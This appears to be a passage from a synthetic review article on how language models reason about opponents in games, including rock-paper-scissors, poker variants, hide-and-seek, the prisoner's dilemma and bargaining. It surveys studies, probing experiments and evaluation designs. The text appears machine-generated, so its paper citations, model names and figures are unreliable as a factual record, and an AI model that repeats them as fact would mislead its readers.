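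Staying near equilibrium can also mean passing up easy profits. In a game with three cards, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked out that a player holding the jack should bluff nine times in thirteen. But Llama 3.3 70B called every bet with the queen, and Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed against Llama. With only one deal and no history, Astra could not learn that Llama never folds.

### Six models play rock-paper-scissors

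In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) studied repeated matches among six models that have since been superseded: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played three 50-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against every other model and against itself, at temperature 1.

A tie gave each player 2 points. Most wins scored 3 to 1, but rock beat scissors 4 to 0. The equilibrium is one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors, with more paper because it beats rock, the move with the biggest possible win. This uneven mix distinguishes players that follow the equilibrium from players that spread their moves evenly.

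The models spread their moves evenly. Against an opponent who does so, always playing rock averages 2.33 points per round, a third of a point more than a tie, or nearly 17 extra points over 50 rounds. But the models could not calculate this at the start, because the prompt that Zheng and colleagues print states only that a win is worth more than a tie and a tie more than a loss. Players saw the actual amounts in the feedback after each round. Zheng and colleagues based their experiment on an earlier one with human players, who also spread their moves about evenly.

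The order of the moves was less balanced. In 63 of 126 records of a model's play, the next move depended detectably on whether the model had just won, lost or tied. At the usual 5 percent significance level, chance alone would produce about six such records. The models' other 63 records may contain weaker patterns that the test missed. Among people, 36 of 90 showed the same detectable dependence.

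After a loss, many models tended to switch to the move that their last one would have beaten. A model that lost with rock against paper would then play scissors. This amounts to playing whatever beats the opponent's last move, as the players in the six-round cycle do. GPT-4o and o1 did this after more than 70 percent of their losses. The two Claude models tended to make the same switch even after a win.

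An opponent can gain by detecting a habit this strong. Suppose a model makes this switch after 70 percent of its losses and otherwise picks evenly between the other two moves. An opponent who has just won should copy the model's losing move. If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, this earns an average of 0.55 points in the next round, and the opponent can do the same after each win.

Each loss by the model gives about 0.28 nats of evidence for the habit over random play, so an opponent already testing for this habit needs about 11 losses to reach odds of 20 to 1. If the model loses a third of its rounds, that takes about 32 rounds. The opponent could then exploit the habit for the last 18 rounds of a 50-round match, but a 24-round match would end before the odds reached 20 to 1.

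### When rock against paper counts triple

In the variant of rock-paper-scissors where paper's win over rock is worth 3 points, the models had all the information they needed, because the prompt that Georgousis and colleagues used states the points for every win. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, then

- rock earns s − 3p on average,
- paper earns 3r − s,
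- scissors earns p − r.

All three are zero when r equals p and s is three times as large, which is the 20-20-60 mix given in the first section. Scissors is played most often, even though winning with it is still worth only 1 point, because it beats paper, which is attractive for its large prize.

Many models nevertheless stayed close to uniform play, and their totals were near zero. Two uniform players would also average zero, because the game is symmetric. But always playing paper against a uniform player earns (3 − 1)/3, or two thirds of a point per round on average. That comes to 16 points over 24 rounds, about twice the standard deviation of the score between two uniform players. Moving halfway from uniform play to the equilibrium mix only halves this gain, so a player that adjusted modestly would still be quite exploitable.

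In this variant, uniform play is therefore a large and simple regularity, and when two models both play uniformly, each misses the chance to exploit the other.

An opponent would need about 21 rounds to reach 20-to-1 odds that it faced uniform play and not the equilibrium mix. But it could try paper sooner, because paper averages zero against an equilibrium player and would lose on average only if the other player noticed and responded with scissors. Georgousis and colleagues report that stronger models adapted better to the changed payoffs, especially against exploitable programs, so some of them may have moved in the right direction.

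### Equilibria that need no randomness

The models play closer to equilibrium when it consists of a fixed move. In Zheng and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 always defected when the prompt announced a single round, as the equilibrium requires, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 37.5 percent of the time. When the prompt instead said that the game would continue after each round with probability zero, which describes the same game, Claude cooperated every time.

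In Georgousis and colleagues' 16-round version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round against copies of themselves and scored 64 points each. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 defected much more often. When both players used extended reasoning and a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 32 points in every match, the total for defecting in every round.

Another variant changed the payoffs to those of a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation pays 6 each and a lone defector gets only 4. Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now equilibria of a single round. The models that had always cooperated still did so almost every time, now for 96 points, and DeepSeek R1 still mostly defected. Each could reach an equilibrium of the new game by keeping its old habit, so the match results don't show whether it had worked out the new incentives. (The captions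 for two of the variants appear to be swapped. The table for the version that changes only the names of the moves reports 96 points for steady cooperation, which is impossible with the original payoffs.)

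## Where the models' own inference fails

A scripted opponent follows a rule that the experimenter knows, so there is something for the model to infer. The experimenter can calculate what a player who inferred the rule perfectly would score, and can check each step between the history and the model's move. Measuring how much evidence the history contains also helps the experimenter distinguish failed inference from weak evidence.

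### Rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs

Wang and colleagues had four models play 300-round matches against programs that Brockbank and Vul had written for an experiment with 411 people. Each model played 20 matches against each program. The researchers based the prompt closely on the instructions given to the people. In it, they listed every past round, told the model to consider the opponent's strategy, and asked only for a move, although the model could reason before answering.

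Seven of the programs follow a fixed rule 90 percent of the time. The other eight adapt by counting the player's habits, predicting the next move from the counts, and always playing whatever beats it. A player who moves at random wins a third of the rounds against any of them.

| Program | What its next move depends on | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, four easiest | Its own last move, or the player's | Well above chance | Higher than people |
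| Fixed, next two | Its own last move and the last result | Near chance | Above chance |
| Fixed, hardest | Its own last two moves and the last result | Near chance | Near chance |
| Adaptive, two hardest | Counts of the player's habits | Below chance | Slightly above chance |

Against the other six adaptive programs, the three frontier models also won more often than people, though win rates were mostly lower than against the fixed rules. The models' main advantage was that they came close to their best win rate sooner, while people eventually reached a similar one. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, did about as badly as people against the harder programs, and its win rate fell as the match went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't combine the information in a long history.

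These results are a large advance on an earlier ten-round test that Wang and colleagues cite, in which GPT-3.5 did no better than random play. But even the frontier models failed against the hardest fixed program. A weak signal can't explain that, because the prompt contained all the evidence they needed. The program's last two moves and the player's last move define 27 situations. If these came up at random, a player would have seen all of them after about 105 rounds. From then on, the player could predict that the program would do what it did last time in the same situation, and be right more than 80 percent of the time, with almost 200 rounds left to play.

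The adaptive programs are even more predictable in principle, because they don't play 10 percent of their moves at random. Suppose a program counts what the player does after each move, and the player has usually followed rock with paper. After the next rock, the program will expect paper and play scissors, so the player should play rock again. After enough repetitions, the program will expect rock and play paper, and the player should switch to scissors. Someone who kept the same counts as the program could win nearly every round, except when the counts are tied and the program guesses. But the frontier models won only slightly more than a third of the rounds against the two hardest of these programs. A near-chance score against an adaptive opponent is therefore poor evidence that the opponent is hard to predict.

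### What the fitted programs suggest

To find out how the models chose their moves, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Programs scored higher if they predicted a player's next move well and were easy to understand. For each kind of player, the researchers then picked the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best one.

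All the chosen programs have a value table, which records how well each reply has scored, and an opponent model, which counts the opponent's moves to forecast the next one. In the programs for people and for GPT OSS 120B, the opponent model records only how often the opponent has played each move. In the two Gemini programs, it tracks how the opponent's next move depends on its previous one, and in the GPT 5.1 program, on its previous two. Wang and colleagues conclude that the frontier models win more because they keep more detailed models of the opponent.

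Another difference between the programs could also explain the gap. After each round, the programs for the frontier models update the value of the replies they didn't play, since the opponent's move reveals what those would have earned. The program for people updates only the reply it played, so it needs more rounds to fill its table.

This matters for the two middle programs, whose next move depends on whether they won, lost or tied. An opponent model that tracks only the opponent's own moves can't represent such a rule, but a value table with a separate entry for each combination of last moves can. Once a player is winning almost every round, though, the program almost always applies its rule for losses, so its last move is enough to predict its next one. The value table may therefore account for the first wins and the opponent model for the later ones.

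None of the fitted programs accounts for the possibility that the opponent is modelling the player. Wang and colleagues link this to the poor results against adaptive programs, which do model the player. The programs for the three frontier models also predict one another's moves almost equally well, so a match between two different frontier models may resemble self-play in some ways.

The programs are only hypotheses about how the models play. The one for Gemini 2.5 Flash assigns an average probability of about 49 percent to the move the model made, compared with 33 percent for a random guess, so much of the model's behaviour remains unexplained.

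### Reading an estimate from inside the model

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for a model of the opponent inside three language models with published weights: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Each game had two moves, A and B, with random payoffs between 0 and 10. The opponent played A with a fixed probability, and the prompt showed the payoffs and up to 30 rounds of history.

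As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates some fact from these numbers. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results. If the estimate is a probability, it then converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. Sobotka and colleagues found the weights by training their probes on 2,600 games for which they knew the right answer, then tested the probes on 800 other games. They used the hidden state at the last point before the model outputs its move.

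Sobotka and colleagues also asked the models directly for the opponent's probabilities, and the probes' estimates were closer to the truth than the models' own answers. They call what the probe recovers an "internal belief", meaning only that the information is present in an accessible form, which doesn't show that the model uses it.

A probe might infer the opponent's strategy itself from past moves that the model merely stores. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a predictor of the same linear form on the raw history and payoffs from Llama's games. It estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. The share of A moves so far is already a good estimate, so for this simple kind of opponent, an accurate probe may reveal little more than a running count of moves.

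The same method gave a different result when it was used to estimate the game's equilibrium or identify which of two described types the opponent was. Neither can be computed as a weighted sum of the prompt's features, and the raw-history predictor did no better than chance. The probe did much better, so the model must have done part of the calculation. Other checks supported this conclusion. A more flexible, nonlinear probe showed the same pattern of successes and failures, and renaming the moves made little difference to accuracy.

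The comparison with the models' own answers still favours the probe. Sobotka and colleagues drew the opponent's probability of playing A uniformly at random, so the best estimate of it after two A moves in a row is 75 percent, not 100. A probe trained on thousands of such games can learn how far to keep its estimates from 0 and 100 percent after a short history. The models had no such training, and the prompt didn't say how the opponents were chosen. This difference may explain some of the gap between the information in a model and its answers.

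### Where the estimates go wrong

The probes became less accurate when identifying the opponent took more steps. In the simplest version, the prompt described two types of opponent, such as one that plays A 28 percent of the time and one that plays it 63 percent of the time. The probes for the larger models picked the right type in more than 75 percent of games. Some of the errors may come from weak evidence, since even an ideal reader would often be wrong when the two strategies are similar.

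In a harder version, each type had one strategy for "blue" rounds and another for "red" rounds, and the history gave the colour of every round. Accuracy fell below 65 percent. Weak evidence is a poor explanation for the drop, because every round still provides evidence and the second pair of strategies gives the types another chance to differ. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could write out their reasoning before answering, identified the type more accurately in this version than in the simpler one.

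Sobotka and colleagues tested how easily a probe could recover each of the opponent's past moves from Llama's hidden state in round 15. The first and most recent moves were the easiest to recover, while the probe needed more training to recover those in the middle. The researchers warn that an opponent could exploit this by behaving well at the start and end of a match and deviating in between. The experiment did not test this, because it measured how easily each move could be recovered, not how much it affects the model's choice.

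Sobotka and colleagues also tested how the probes' estimates change as new evidence arrives. In the example where the opponent plays A either 28 or 63 percent of the time, Bayes' rule says that each A should multiply the odds in favour of the second type by 2.25, whether it comes in round 2 or round 15. In the two-move games, the correlation between the changes in the probes' estimates and the changes Bayes' rule requires fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. Llama's estimates changed by about the right amount early on, but the model increasingly underreacted to new moves. This does little harm against a fixed opponent that the model has already identified, but more against one that changes its play. The correlation also fell for the beliefs stated by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but more slowly.

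### From estimate to move

A model can hold an accurate estimate of its opponent without making full use of it. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that the three models would have raised their expected payoff in about 95 percent of 1,000 games by best-responding to the estimates in their own hidden states.

That figure makes the failure look more uniform than it is, because the researchers compared the best response with the model's full set of move probabilities. A model that gave the right move a 97 percent probability would still count as improvable. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's payoffs covered 34 percent of the distance from random to perfect play, equivalent to choosing the better move about two-thirds of the time if every game had the same stakes. Best-responding to the estimate in Llama's hidden state would have recovered 96 percent of what it lost.

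Part of the loss came from Llama's preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90 percent when A was the best response, but gave B much less when B was the best response, even if the hidden estimate clearly favoured B. The preference stayed with A after the researchers reversed the order of the moves in the prompt. Foster's models had similar quirks.

The researchers also changed the estimate during play by adding the probe's weights to the hidden state, pushing it towards what it would contain against a different opponent. This brought the model's move probabilities closer to those it would have had against that opponent in about 70 percent of the two-move games, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The information therefore has some influence on the move. That influence may be weak, or the probe may capture only part of what the model uses to choose.

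Stating the estimate in the prompt affected the models' moves more, but it didn't reliably raise their payoffs. These models had trouble using information about an opponent even when they were given it directly.

The models tested earlier are now old, and they also had to answer with a single letter. Sobotka and colleagues repeated the payoff comparison with GPT-5.4 mini. Its hidden states aren't public, so they used the beliefs it stated. Best-responding to those beliefs would have helped in only 8.5 percent of games with two possible moves, and in 28.1 percent of games with three. The step from belief to move may therefore still cause errors in rock-paper-scissors, which has three moves, but it doesn't look like the main weakness of newer models.

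### Inferring a belief and using one

GPT-5.4, the full-size model, is weak at an earlier step. Xie and colleagues tested it on their hide-and-seek game, where the seeker wins a point by choosing the same location as the hider and loses a point otherwise. The opponents were the learning programs described earlier, which estimate what the model will do and respond to that estimate. Throughout the game, the researchers knew the probability that the opponent assigned to the model choosing a given location, which they call the opponent's belief, and the probability that the opponent would choose that location itself.

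GPT-5.4 read recorded histories of up to nine rounds and forecast the opponent's next move. In one version of the task it gave only the forecast, and in another it first had to estimate the opponent's belief. Neither version specified the kind of opponent. The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the reported probability and the true one.

| | Forecast of the opponent's move | Estimate of the opponent's belief |
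|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, forecast only | 0.064 | – |
| GPT-5.4, belief and forecast | 0.059 | 0.027 |
| Always answering 50 percent | 0.059 (other matches) | 0.013 |
| Predictor trained on similar matches | 0.019 | – |

An error of 0.06 means a typical forecast was about 25 percentage points off. GPT-5.4 seems to have done about as well as always answering 50 percent, though the comparison is approximate because the constant-guess figure for forecasts comes from 60 other matches against the same kinds of opponents. Asking for the opponent's belief first made no reliable difference to the forecasts.

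GPT-5.4's estimates of the opponent's belief were clearly less accurate than a constant guess of 50 percent, but they may still have contained some information. In such short histories the opponents' beliefs stay fairly close to 50 percent, so an estimate that is on the right side of 50 percent but too extreme can have a larger error than the constant guess.

To test whether GPT-5.4 could use a correct belief, Xie and colleagues took 54 decisions from six matches and put the opponent's true belief in the prompt. Forecast error fell from 0.043 with the model's own estimate to 0.015 with the true belief. GPT-5.4 chose the better location in 96 percent of decisions, up from 67 percent.

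Once GPT-5.4 is told what its opponent believes, it has little left to infer. For example, a seeker told that the opponent expects it to look in location 1 can conclude that the opponent will probably hide in location 0, so it should look there. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple rule would be enough. Their experiment still shows that GPT-5.4 can carry out the last steps of the inference. In a separate test, it chose a best response to its own stated forecast in all 54 decisions, across three answer formats.

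GPT-5.4 needed correct beliefs, not just any beliefs, to choose well. It lost about 0.30 more points per decision when the researchers gave it beliefs from other matches than when they gave it the true beliefs. When it used its own estimates, it lost 0.19 more points than with the true beliefs. Its estimates therefore led to better choices than beliefs from the wrong match, even though the estimates had a larger average error than a constant guess.

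GPT-5.4 could also do the opponent's calculations. In another test, Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's exact learning rules and starting state, and it had to update that state each round using its own previous answers. Its forecasts were within a tenth of a percentage point of the true probability in 52 of 54 cases. Its difficulty without the rules was therefore in working out from a short history what kind of learner it was facing, rather than in the arithmetic.

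How much of this error is the model's fault depends on how much could be inferred from so few rounds. The trained predictor in the table used the same observations and had less than a third of GPT-5.4's error, so the histories did contain useful information. But the predictor had already been fitted to the patterns of this family of opponents in other matches, whereas GPT-5.4 had to consider every kind of opponent. The comparison shows that accurate forecasts are possible with the right training, but not how well an ideal predictor would do without it.

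### Telling a model its opponent's strategy

Shadarevian and colleagues measured the value of knowing an opponent's strategy in their generated card games. They had three language models write programs that played 20 of the games. Other models played against these programs. The rulebook included a full description of the program's strategy in the disclosed version, but not in the hidden version.

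On the same deals, disclosure raised the players' results by an average of 0.72 chips per game (95 percent interval 0.19 to 1.30). For five games, the researchers also calculated the best and worst possible responses to each program and scored the players on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
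| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are due to chance. When given a description of each program's strategy, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploited the programs almost perfectly, in games far more complicated than hide-and-seek. Llama 3.3 70B scored the same with and without the description. This fits Sobotka and colleagues' finding that the closely related Llama 3.1 70B often failed to act on information it had.

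The drop from 1.02 to 0.81 indicates how much a model could gain by working out its opponent, not how badly models infer. Each match was a single deal, so a player facing a hidden program had almost nothing to learn from. Shadarevian and colleagues state that they didn't test whether a model could work out its opponent over repeated play.

### Reasoning about the opponent

Shadarevian and colleagues had another language model score 9,778 of the players' written reasoning traces for how much they discussed the opponent's behaviour, the players' private cards and future moves. Players that reasoned more about private information tended to win more in games where it matters most, and players that planned more tended to win more in games where the best move depends on later play. Reasoning about the opponent showed no such link with winning.

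These are correlations, and a single deal gives a model little to reason about. Longer matches give it more evidence, but it can still draw the wrong conclusion. Das and Dube's reasoning model, for example, mistook a tit-for-tat player for an unconditional defector.

More reasoning doesn't consistently help. Shadarevian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning settings for four models on identical deals. All four models won more chips at the higher setting, but the gain was clear only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In hide-and-seek, Xie and colleagues found that more reasoning effort didn't steadily improve results against their most sophisticated training opponent, which models how the other player learns.

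### Attempts to repair the chain

Making the model write down each step may help. In live 50-round matches, Xie and colleagues asked models to name the opponent's likely strategy, predict its next move and state the best reply before choosing. Against the same sophisticated learner, GPT-5.4 gained 9 points per match as hider, equivalent to winning another 9 percent of the rounds. As seeker it gained 1.7 points, which could be chance. Against a win-stay/lose-shift program, the smaller Qwen2.5-32B scored 27 points per match lower as seeker and 32 lower as hider with this format than when it simply named a move. The Qwen model comparisons used separate runs whose prompts and settings sometimes differed, so the format may not account for all of the change.

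A model can write down its reasoning steps even when they don't follow from one another. As hider, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B chose the right location given its own prediction of the opponent's choice in 959 of 1,000 decisions. As seeker, it did so in only 394, and usually chose the location it did not expect the opponent to choose, which is correct only for a hider.

Training can correct this kind of error. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 9,600 decisions labelled with the winning reply to the opponent's actual next move. Against the sophisticated learner, the model's average result improved from −13.5 to +2.3 points per match as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. It may have improved partly because it was no longer easy to exploit. A version trained to write out the steps also played better, but its forecasts remained poor. Their mean squared error fell from 0.168 to 0.131, still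 higher than the 0.052 for always answering 50 percent.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Predicting the opponent's move correctly earned the most reward, with less for the right reply and the right final choice. The table shows the results after 600 training updates, averaged over 20 matches of 50 rounds in each role. A player who won every round would score 50.

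| Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay/lose-shift | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Random with a fixed bias | +8.5 | +8.9 |
| Learner that estimates the model's habits | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Learner that models how the model learns | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

The trained model won about 88 percent of its rounds as seeker against win-stay/lose-shift, a program that follows a simple rule, and broke even with the learning programs. Xie and colleagues have no results for the same model before this training, so the table doesn't show how much the training added. In a later experiment, they rewarded accurate probabilities instead. The model's written steps then agreed with each other more than 99 percent of the time, so its conclusions followed from its forecasts, but those forecasts were still worse than always forecasting 50 percent.

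The matches against GPT-5.4 are the most relevant to play between language models, and training on scripted opponents carried over badly to them. GPT-5.4 won about 59 percent of the rounds when the trained model was the seeker and 67 percent when the trained model was the hider. The model trained on winning replies did better as seeker, gaining 1.9 points per match, but lost 14.7 points per match as hider. Kang's simulation method has been tested only against copies of the same model.

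These lopsided scores also show that matches between two language models don't always end near zero. Over 50 rounds, GPT-5.4 profited from the trained model's habits. It may have inferred those habits from the history, or its own way of playing may have happened to beat them. Xie and colleagues recorded no forecasts from GPT-5.4 during these matches that could show which explanation is right.

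## Evaluations that separate a poor reader from an unreadable opponent

Suppose two language models play 24 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and finish one point apart. At least four situations could produce that score:

- Both play near equilibrium, so neither has anything to exploit.
- Both have exploitable habits, but neither notices the other's.
- Both notice patterns and exploit them, but each keeps changing its play in response, so the gains cancel out.
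- The players have small habits that nobody could find in 24 rounds.

An experimenter can check whether a model plays near equilibrium by fitting the strongest possible exploiter to records of the model's moves, then having the two play new matches. If the exploiter gains almost nothing, the model is probably hard to exploit. If the exploiter wins clearly but the models forecast each other's moves no better than chance, the models are failing to detect exploitable habits.

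To check whether the players' adaptations cancel out, the experimenter can replace one player with a program that imitates its recorded habits but never changes them. A model that tied with the live player but beats the imitation was already inferring the live player's habits, while one that never detected them will score near zero against the imitation too. The test works only if the fitted exploiter also beats the imitation, since otherwise the imitation may have failed to reproduce the habits.

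The experimenter can check whether the match was too short by giving longer and longer histories to a statistical program designed to find the opponent's habit. If the program fails at 24 rounds and succeeds at 300, the models' failure to find the habit at 24 doesn't show that they are poor readers.

If one model plays near equilibrium, the match does not show how well the other reads opponents. Only matches against different opponents can show that.

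### Opponents with known rules

Scripted opponents are most useful as a graded panel, from a program with an obvious pattern to one that plays the exact equilibrium. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) used a small panel like this for 100-hand matches of Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck. One opponent always calls, another folds whenever it can, and a third plays a computed equilibrium strategy. A panel can also vary how deeply the opponent reasons. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, the opponent was an algorithm that played 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors at one of three levels of reasoning about the other player.

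In 2023, Lanctot and colleagues assembled a much larger panel of 43 tournament programs for rock-paper-scissors. Eighteen were simple programs that the organiser had planted in the first tournament, and the other 25 were contestants' entries. Lanctot and colleagues measured each player's population return and within-population exploitability over 1,000-round matches. Population return is the player's average score against a randomly chosen program from the panel. Within-population exploitability is how much the player loses on average to whichever program does best against it.

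Neither return nor exploitability is enough alone. A player that chooses moves uniformly at random is almost unexploitable but has a return of zero, while a player that beats many weak programs may lose heavily to one strong one. Researchers had Chinchilla, an early language model from Google DeepMind, predict the opponent's next move from the history, and always played the move that beats the prediction. Increasing the model's size from 7 to 70 billion parameters barely changed its return, from 199 to 201, but cut its loss to its toughest opponent from 165 points to 46.

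| Player | Population return | Loss to its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, winner of the second tournament | 288 | 4 |
| PopRL, trained on the programs and a copy | 258 | 11 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 201 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 193 | 67 |
| Regret minimiser | 165 | 16 |
| IMPALA, trained against a copy | 16 | 9 |
| Uniform play | 0 | 9 |
| Q-learning, trained against a copy | −1 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

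Q-learning and IMPALA, two reinforcement-learning methods, scored much like a uniform player when they trained against a copy that was also learning. (Lanctot and colleagues print a combined score of +8.1 for Q-learning, but return minus exploitability gives −9.1, the figure that Hennes and colleagues use.) In this kind of training, each player punishes the other's patterns until few remain, so neither gets much practice at exploiting an opponent that plays rock every round.

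The training opponents mattered more than the learning method. IMPALA reached a return of about 220 when it trained against the 43 programs instead of a copy of itself. When Lanctot and colleagues left ten programs out of training, it averaged 120 to 130 points against those ten. PopRL, which combined the two kinds of training, did even better and was hard to exploit. The regret minimiser had a high return without training on the programs because it keeps learning during each match, shifting towards whatever rule would have earned the most so far.

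Later results on the same panel show a similar trade-off. Hennes and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs that respond to its own earlier programs. The search method that produced the least exploitable programs, with a worst loss of 25 points, also had the lowest return, about 50, of the program-writing methods they compared. They explain that the search favoured holding up against strong strategies over taking points from weak ones.

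A population return depends heavily on which programs are in the population. Six weak programs, including always-rock and one that cycles through the moves in order, account for two-thirds of Chinchilla's total. Their code has also been public for more than twenty years, so newer models may have seen it in training. An evaluator who wants to measure inference rather than recall should write new programs.

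Within-population exploitability also understates a program's true exploitability, because the panel may not include the opponent that would exploit it most. Lanctot and colleagues trained new players specifically to beat each program, and these players gained an average of 420 points per match, compared with 316 for the best opponent in the panel.

### Scoring the forecast

Game scores show how well a model plays, so an experimenter who wants to know what the model has inferred about its opponent should ask it to forecast the opponent's moves. The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a game with two moves, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a move and the outcome, which is 1 if the opponent made that move and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and Xie and colleagues note that always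 answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

For rock-paper-scissors, we can add up the squared differences for all three moves. A forecast of one third each always scores (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or 0.667, whatever the opponent does. If the opponent's true probabilities are q₁, q₂ and q₃ and the forecast is f₁, f₂ and f₃, the expected score is

Σ(fᵢ − qᵢ)² + (1 − Σqᵢ²).

The first part is the forecaster's error and the second is the opponent's own randomness, which no forecaster can remove. The second part is 0.667 for an opponent that plays uniformly at random, so a score of 0.667 is perfect against that opponent. It is zero for a program that always plays rock, and the same score then means the forecaster has learned nothing.

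With a scripted opponent, the experimenter knows the true probabilities and can compute the first part directly, which removes a lot of noise. If the opponent plays rock 43 percent of the time, a perfect forecaster's Brier score is only 0.015 better than the score of a forecaster who always gives each move a probability of one third. Detecting this difference at two standard errors would take about 390 rounds if the forecasts were scored on the moves the opponent happened to make, but a single forecast is enough when they are scored against the known probabilities.

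Forecast accuracy also doesn't fully determine how well a model plays. In the hide-and-seek game that Xie and colleagues used, every forecast on the same side of 50 percent leads to the same best move, so a model can play better without forecasting more accurately. A model can also forecast well and then ignore its forecast. Xie and colleagues therefore also calculated expected regret, which is how much worse the chosen move does on average than the best available move, given the opponent's true probabilities.

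### Fixed and altered histories

In a live match, each model's moves change what its opponent does, so two models see different evidence. Showing every model the same recorded histories removes this difference, as in Xie and colleagues' forecasting tests. The experimenter can also give these histories to simple programs for comparison, such as one that counts the opponent's past moves and forecasts that the same frequencies will continue. A model that does worse than this program has missed something in the history that counting would have found.

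Fixed histories don't test how a model handles the consequences of its own moves, so they supplement live matches but don't replace them. Forecasts from the same match are not independent, so Xie and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling whole matches instead of individual rounds.

If both players cooperate in every round, the experimenter has to alter the history. Suppose two models have cooperated for seven rounds of a 16-round prisoner's dilemma. In round 8, the experimenter replaces one player's cooperation with a defection and shows both players the altered history. The player that appears to have defected can't tell that it didn't choose the move, as long as the prompt doesn't include its earlier reasoning.

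The other player's next few moves then show its off-path behaviour. One reply isn't enough to tell the retaliating strategies apart. The test also needs repeating, because even if a model retaliates in all 20 repetitions, its true rate of retaliation could be as low as about 83 percent. Unaltered matches should run alongside as controls, in case the model would have defected anyway.

When a player appears to have defected, the experimenter can ask it to forecast the opponent's reply just before that reply is made. The history contains no evidence of how this opponent responds to defection, so the forecast should be judged against how often models in general retaliate, not against perfect accuracy. The player's later forecasts should improve once it has seen the reply.

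### Baselines

Every measure needs a baseline for players who learn nothing, and that baseline is not always obvious. The comprehension round, for instance, is the earliest round from which a player does at least as well as its opponent in 90 percent of the remaining rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, a random player wins or ties two-thirds of rounds. Two copies of a player that tie every round both get a comprehension round of 1, the best possible result, even if they ignore the history.

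Self-play and cross-play have different baselines. Copies of a model average zero against each other in rock-paper-scissors, so including self-play in a model's average pulls it towards zero. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) separates these conditions in a game where six players contribute to a shared fund and may lose their savings if it falls short. A model plays with copies of itself, with five scripted partners of one type, or in a group made up of two models. The scripted matches have an exact upper baseline, because each player makes only ten moves and a computer can try every sequence. Three hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors have far too many sequences for this, so an experimenter has to derive the best response from the opponent's rule or train a player to find it.

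### Choosing a model as a move

A ranking by average score depends on which opponents took part. Instead of ranking this way, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, had nine versions of language models, along with simpler programs, negotiate over how to divide a set of items that each side valued differently. They used the results to estimate a "meta-game", in which each player's only decision is which negotiator to send, and then looked for its equilibria.

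An example with made-up payoffs shows what this adds. Two flexible negotiators get 5 each. A tough negotiator gets 8 against a flexible one, who gets 2, and two tough negotiators fail to agree and get nothing. If one opponent in ten is tough, the tough negotiator averages 7.2 and the flexible one 4.7. If eight in ten are tough, the averages are 1.6 and 2.6, so the flexible negotiator does better. In the mixed equilibrium, 60 percent of negotiators are tough and both types average 3.2. A third negotiator that averaged 2.6 against this mix would have a regret of 0.6, the amount its user would gain by switching to either of the others.

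Smithline and colleagues measured regret in this way, along with the total value of the deals and whether either side would have preferred the other's share. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, both since superseded, gave the best balance of value and fairness and were the least exploitable. A rigid program called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. An average over matches between language models could easily have hidden these weaknesses if none of the models bargained as rigidly as Tough. *CoopEval* (2026) builds similar meta-games for social dilemmas and compares each payoff with both the equilibrium and the cooperative outcome.

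However, meta-game payoffs don't show why a model loses. In the example, a flexible negotiator that correctly infers its opponent will never give way should still accept 2, because it would otherwise get nothing. It is exploitable in this sense without being a poor reader. To tell whether a model that accepts 2 has read its opponent correctly, an experimenter would still need the model's forecast of what the opponent would do if the model refused.

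### A benchmark that needed correcting

An evaluation can also find equilibrium play that isn't there. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) rechecked their earlier release against the raw replies of seven models and withdrew several of its main findings.

In one game, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least as high. The higher claim earns 3 points. Players also decide how high a claim must be before they challenge it. A challenger who catches a bluff gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4, but a challenger who makes a false accusation loses 2 and the accused player gains 2.

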